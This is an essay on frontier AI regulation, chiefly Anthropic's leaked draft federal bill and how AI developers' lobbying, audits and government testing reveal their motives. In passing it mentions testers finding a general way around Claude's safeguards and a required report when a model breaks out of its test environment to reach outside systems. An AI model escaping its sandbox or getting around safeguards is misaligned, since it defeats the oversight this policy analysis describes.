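The draft is weaker than the framework on several points that would constrain Anthropic. Its grounds for blocking a model leave out automated AI research, which Anthropic does a lot of. It also requires a danger to be imminent, and a judge might decide that a model likely to help somebody build a weapon next year does not qualify.

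Anthropic says it took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, where they protect the public by helping define which dangers a company must assess and report. In the draft, they protect the developer by limiting when the government may act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that AI-powered fraud would not count.

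The override of state law is the clearest mismatch. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety law, argued that the draft failed the framework's own condition for overriding the states because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. Nathan Calvin objected that it would also stop states from suspending a dangerous model. A federal judge could suspend one only after considering the harm to the developer, and only if officials showed that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than they already were. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects these reactions and concludes that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety.

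Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He thought its rules on auditors' access to information improved on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced that July, but that the draft gave the government much less power to write rules or shut down a model in an emergency. He noted that those are the two powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic's caution about granting them is understandable, since it had recently lost two models to a government order. Requiring court approval also wasn't a reversal, because the June framework had listed it as one option.

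The draft bill's rules for auditors are harder to excuse. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that auditors would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock was surprised that auditors would not need a government licence. Without one, he argued, they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The framework had described this danger in June and suggested rating auditors and assigning the best ones at random.

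Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics that weekend. He described the draft as a translation of the framework, written because lawmakers had asked what it would look like as a bill. He said Anthropic would revise the language on state law, and that the bar for blocking a model couldn't be "so high that the power never gets used". He added that the draft went further than the company's earlier proposals by letting a court halt a model's internal use and by requiring developers to report when a model broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems.

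thezvi accepts that the power over internal use is a big improvement but thinks Cimino missed the main objection, which is that a company circulates the bill it wants and compromises later. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a good illustration of what the draft would do. OpenAI would have had to report it, but a judge could have stopped the model only if much worse harm was imminent.

Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, it would not have protected Anthropic from another order like the one against Fable 5, and fear of the president explains less of the high bar than Bullock suggests. Anthropic may also have wanted a bill that a Republican Congress might pass. Cimino mentioned members who would be reluctant to vote for a law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

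Anthropic did better on this test the year before. In May 2025, Albergotti reported that the company was privately lobbying against a bar on state AI laws, and Amodei took the same position in public the next month. The October draft fails the test, mostly on state law and the threshold. A careful company with timid lobbyists could have written the draft, but it is weak evidence of care because an opportunist would have written something very similar.

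### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes fixes for much of this. He wants the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

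The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor is the clause most likely to hurt Anthropic more than some of its rivals. Companies that rely heavily on AI for research would lose more from the wait, and Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's development work by August. However, OpenAI also uses AI heavily, and Anthropic would gain from the wait if OpenAI's research were speeding up faster than Anthropic's. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days by itself. Parekh (2026) says Reuters also noticed this gap. Officials can use it to estimate roughly how much delay the company will accept when its rivals don't have to wait.

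Anthropic's support for a compulsory biology filter would reveal much less about its motives. Anthropic already has strict filters and loses customers to more permissive competitors. A law requiring every developer to install such filters would cost Anthropic little and remove its competitors' advantage. Such a law might be a very good idea, but the company could support it for purely commercial reasons.

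Who does the testing also matters. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that Amodei's plan would put the industry under evaluators tied to Anthropic through funding, friendship and marriage. The essay would let government agencies do the testing, and the June framework bars evaluators with a financial interest in the developer or a major conflict of interest. Still, Anthropic would be harder to accuse of choosing its own examiner if it supported random assignment of evaluators, or testing by an agency that had previously punished it.

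Critics who want stricter rules worry that developers support mandatory tests because they expect to pass them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so testing each model could give companies a stamp of approval while they continue dangerous work (Common Dreams). If they are right, a developer gives up almost nothing by supporting tests, because the tests would not block a model whose danger they can't detect.

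Bullock liked the essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He wrote that the only federal AI safety bill it had backed was the October draft, which did not attempt what the essay describes. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills, and suggested writing one based on the essay and asking the company to say whether it supported the bill. This would be a fair test, because Amodei has said that getting such measures passed will be one of his top priorities.

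In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill, and officials should draw opposite conclusions in the two cases.

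The new Congress should make Anthropic's position easier to judge. Democrats take control in January, and Purser of AVERI told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential". Once a strict bill has a realistic chance, a large company's lobbying could decide whether it passes, so supporting it would be much riskier for an opportunist. Anthropic also has more influence than it used to. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

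### OpenAI's national rules and the European code

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, less than two months after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Rubio-Licht reports that it was backing the FRONTIER Act within a week. According to Bullock, that bill gives the government stronger powers than the one Anthropic drafted, so OpenAI had taken a tougher public position on federal enforcement than Anthropic.

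OpenAI has been much less keen on state laws. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law, saying such rules belonged at the federal level. In 2025 it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI has also objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supports, and suggested a requirement like Illinois's instead.

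A developer may sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but Congress has yet to pass a federal AI safety law, so opposing a state bill on those grounds amounts, for now, to asking for no law. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act will be better evidence if the company continues to lobby for the bill when the shutdown power comes up for a vote.

OpenAI's federal proposal from June may also be less demanding than it looks, because a developer can comfortably support duties that nobody will be able to enforce for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal's most important duties, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in its framework that there is no mature system of independent evaluators.

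No one has leaked a bill that OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI wrote privately for lawmakers. This makes Anthropic look worse than those companies, though they may have written even weaker bills or none at all.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a more even comparison because all developers were asked to sign the same document. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, but xAI and Meta did not. xAI accepted the safety chapter but objected to the rest, especially on copyright. Meta complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The safety chapter is the most relevant part here because it asks developers, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators for their most dangerous models.

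Signing the code was a small sacrifice, because the AI Act binds all five companies anyway and the code is a convenient way to comply. Meta's refusal is therefore more informative than the others' signatures. Meta gave up easier relations with the Commission to avoid the code's commitments, although it may have sincerely believed that the independent experts who drafted the code had asked for more than the law requires.

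Meta also put $65 million into a political campaign against AI regulation during the 2026 midterms, then withdrew $25 million of it, according to reporting that thezvi quotes. A company's spending is better evidence of what it wants than an essay. Google has supported outside standards more consistently. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. xAI stayed out of METR's trial, even though Musk wants rivals to test each other's models.

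### What governments have been able to test

Several developers have submitted to government testing without being required to by law. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to models before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the full agreements were not public and that the announcement mentioned no penalty for ignoring the results. Companies had made a similar pledge to Britain in 2023. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it, but OpenAI was known only to have shared models already on the market.

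Access improved after that. The American and British institutes published results of joint tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given both institutes versions of Claude without the usual safeguards, and prototypes of the safeguards. The testers found a general way around the safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system. OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which it fixed within one business day.

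This cooperation is real and probably makes the public safer. But in those cases the tests changed a model's safeguards, but not the decision to release it. Neither institute is known to have caused a developer to cancel a model. UK AISI's published results on Mythos Preview supported a restriction that Anthropic had already chosen.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, which is the closest case to a release changing because of what officials found. The order against Fable 5 followed a discovery by Amazon, not a government test. In both cases officials relied on political pressure or export controls, and the testing agreements gave them no power to compel the developers.

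The institutes also don't have to publish everything. If an institute releases no report on a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, found something secret, or never received the model. A developer that let the institutes announce every test, including the start date and the access they had, would remove that doubt without revealing trade secrets.

Officials could also learn a lot from when a developer submits its model for testing. Suppose one developer hands over a model a week before an announced launch, and another does so two months before and sets no launch date until it has the results. Both have submitted to testing, but the first has made a bad result very inconvenient to act on, while the second has accepted a delay it might not want. Under Executive Order 14409's voluntary 30-day programme, officials can compare developers simply by recording who uses the full period.

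### What a good reputation is for after 2028

Illinois will require developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. Its frontier law is the only one among those of California, New York and Illinois with such a requirement, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Amodei lists it among the bills Anthropic helped to pass, and OpenAI recommended something similar to Massachusetts, so support for such a requirement doesn't distinguish the two companies. Their conduct in 2027 might, because a developer that commissions a full audit a year early and publishes the auditor's criticism makes a sacrifice that the law doesn't yet require.

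Once audits are compulsory, undergoing one will reveal nothing about a developer's character. But auditors will still find only the flaws they know how to look for. If an audit finds eight of a model's ten serious flaws, officials depend on the developer to tell them about the other two, which only the developer's engineers may have noticed. The law can punish a developer for giving a false answer much more easily than for failing to mention a problem nobody asked about.

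A reputation for candour would be valuable under mandatory testing, and a developer can start earning it now. Anthropic's disclosure of a fourth intrusion that its first search had missed is evidence of candour. METR's finding that the company's public report understated how much AI was speeding up its research is evidence against it. A regulator could count how many problems each developer reported before an auditor found them and how many the auditor found first.

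Reputation could also help a regulator decide which developers to inspect. Suppose it can make ten inspections a year, and each has a 10% chance of finding a violation at a trusted developer and a 30% chance at a distrusted one. Inspecting each developer five times would find two violations on average. Inspecting the trusted developer three times and the distrusted one seven times would find 2.4. Using all ten inspections on the distrusted developer would find three, but the trusted one would have less reason to comply once it realised it wouldn't be inspected. Companies were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if inspectors had visited recently, so even the most trusted developer should expect some inspections.
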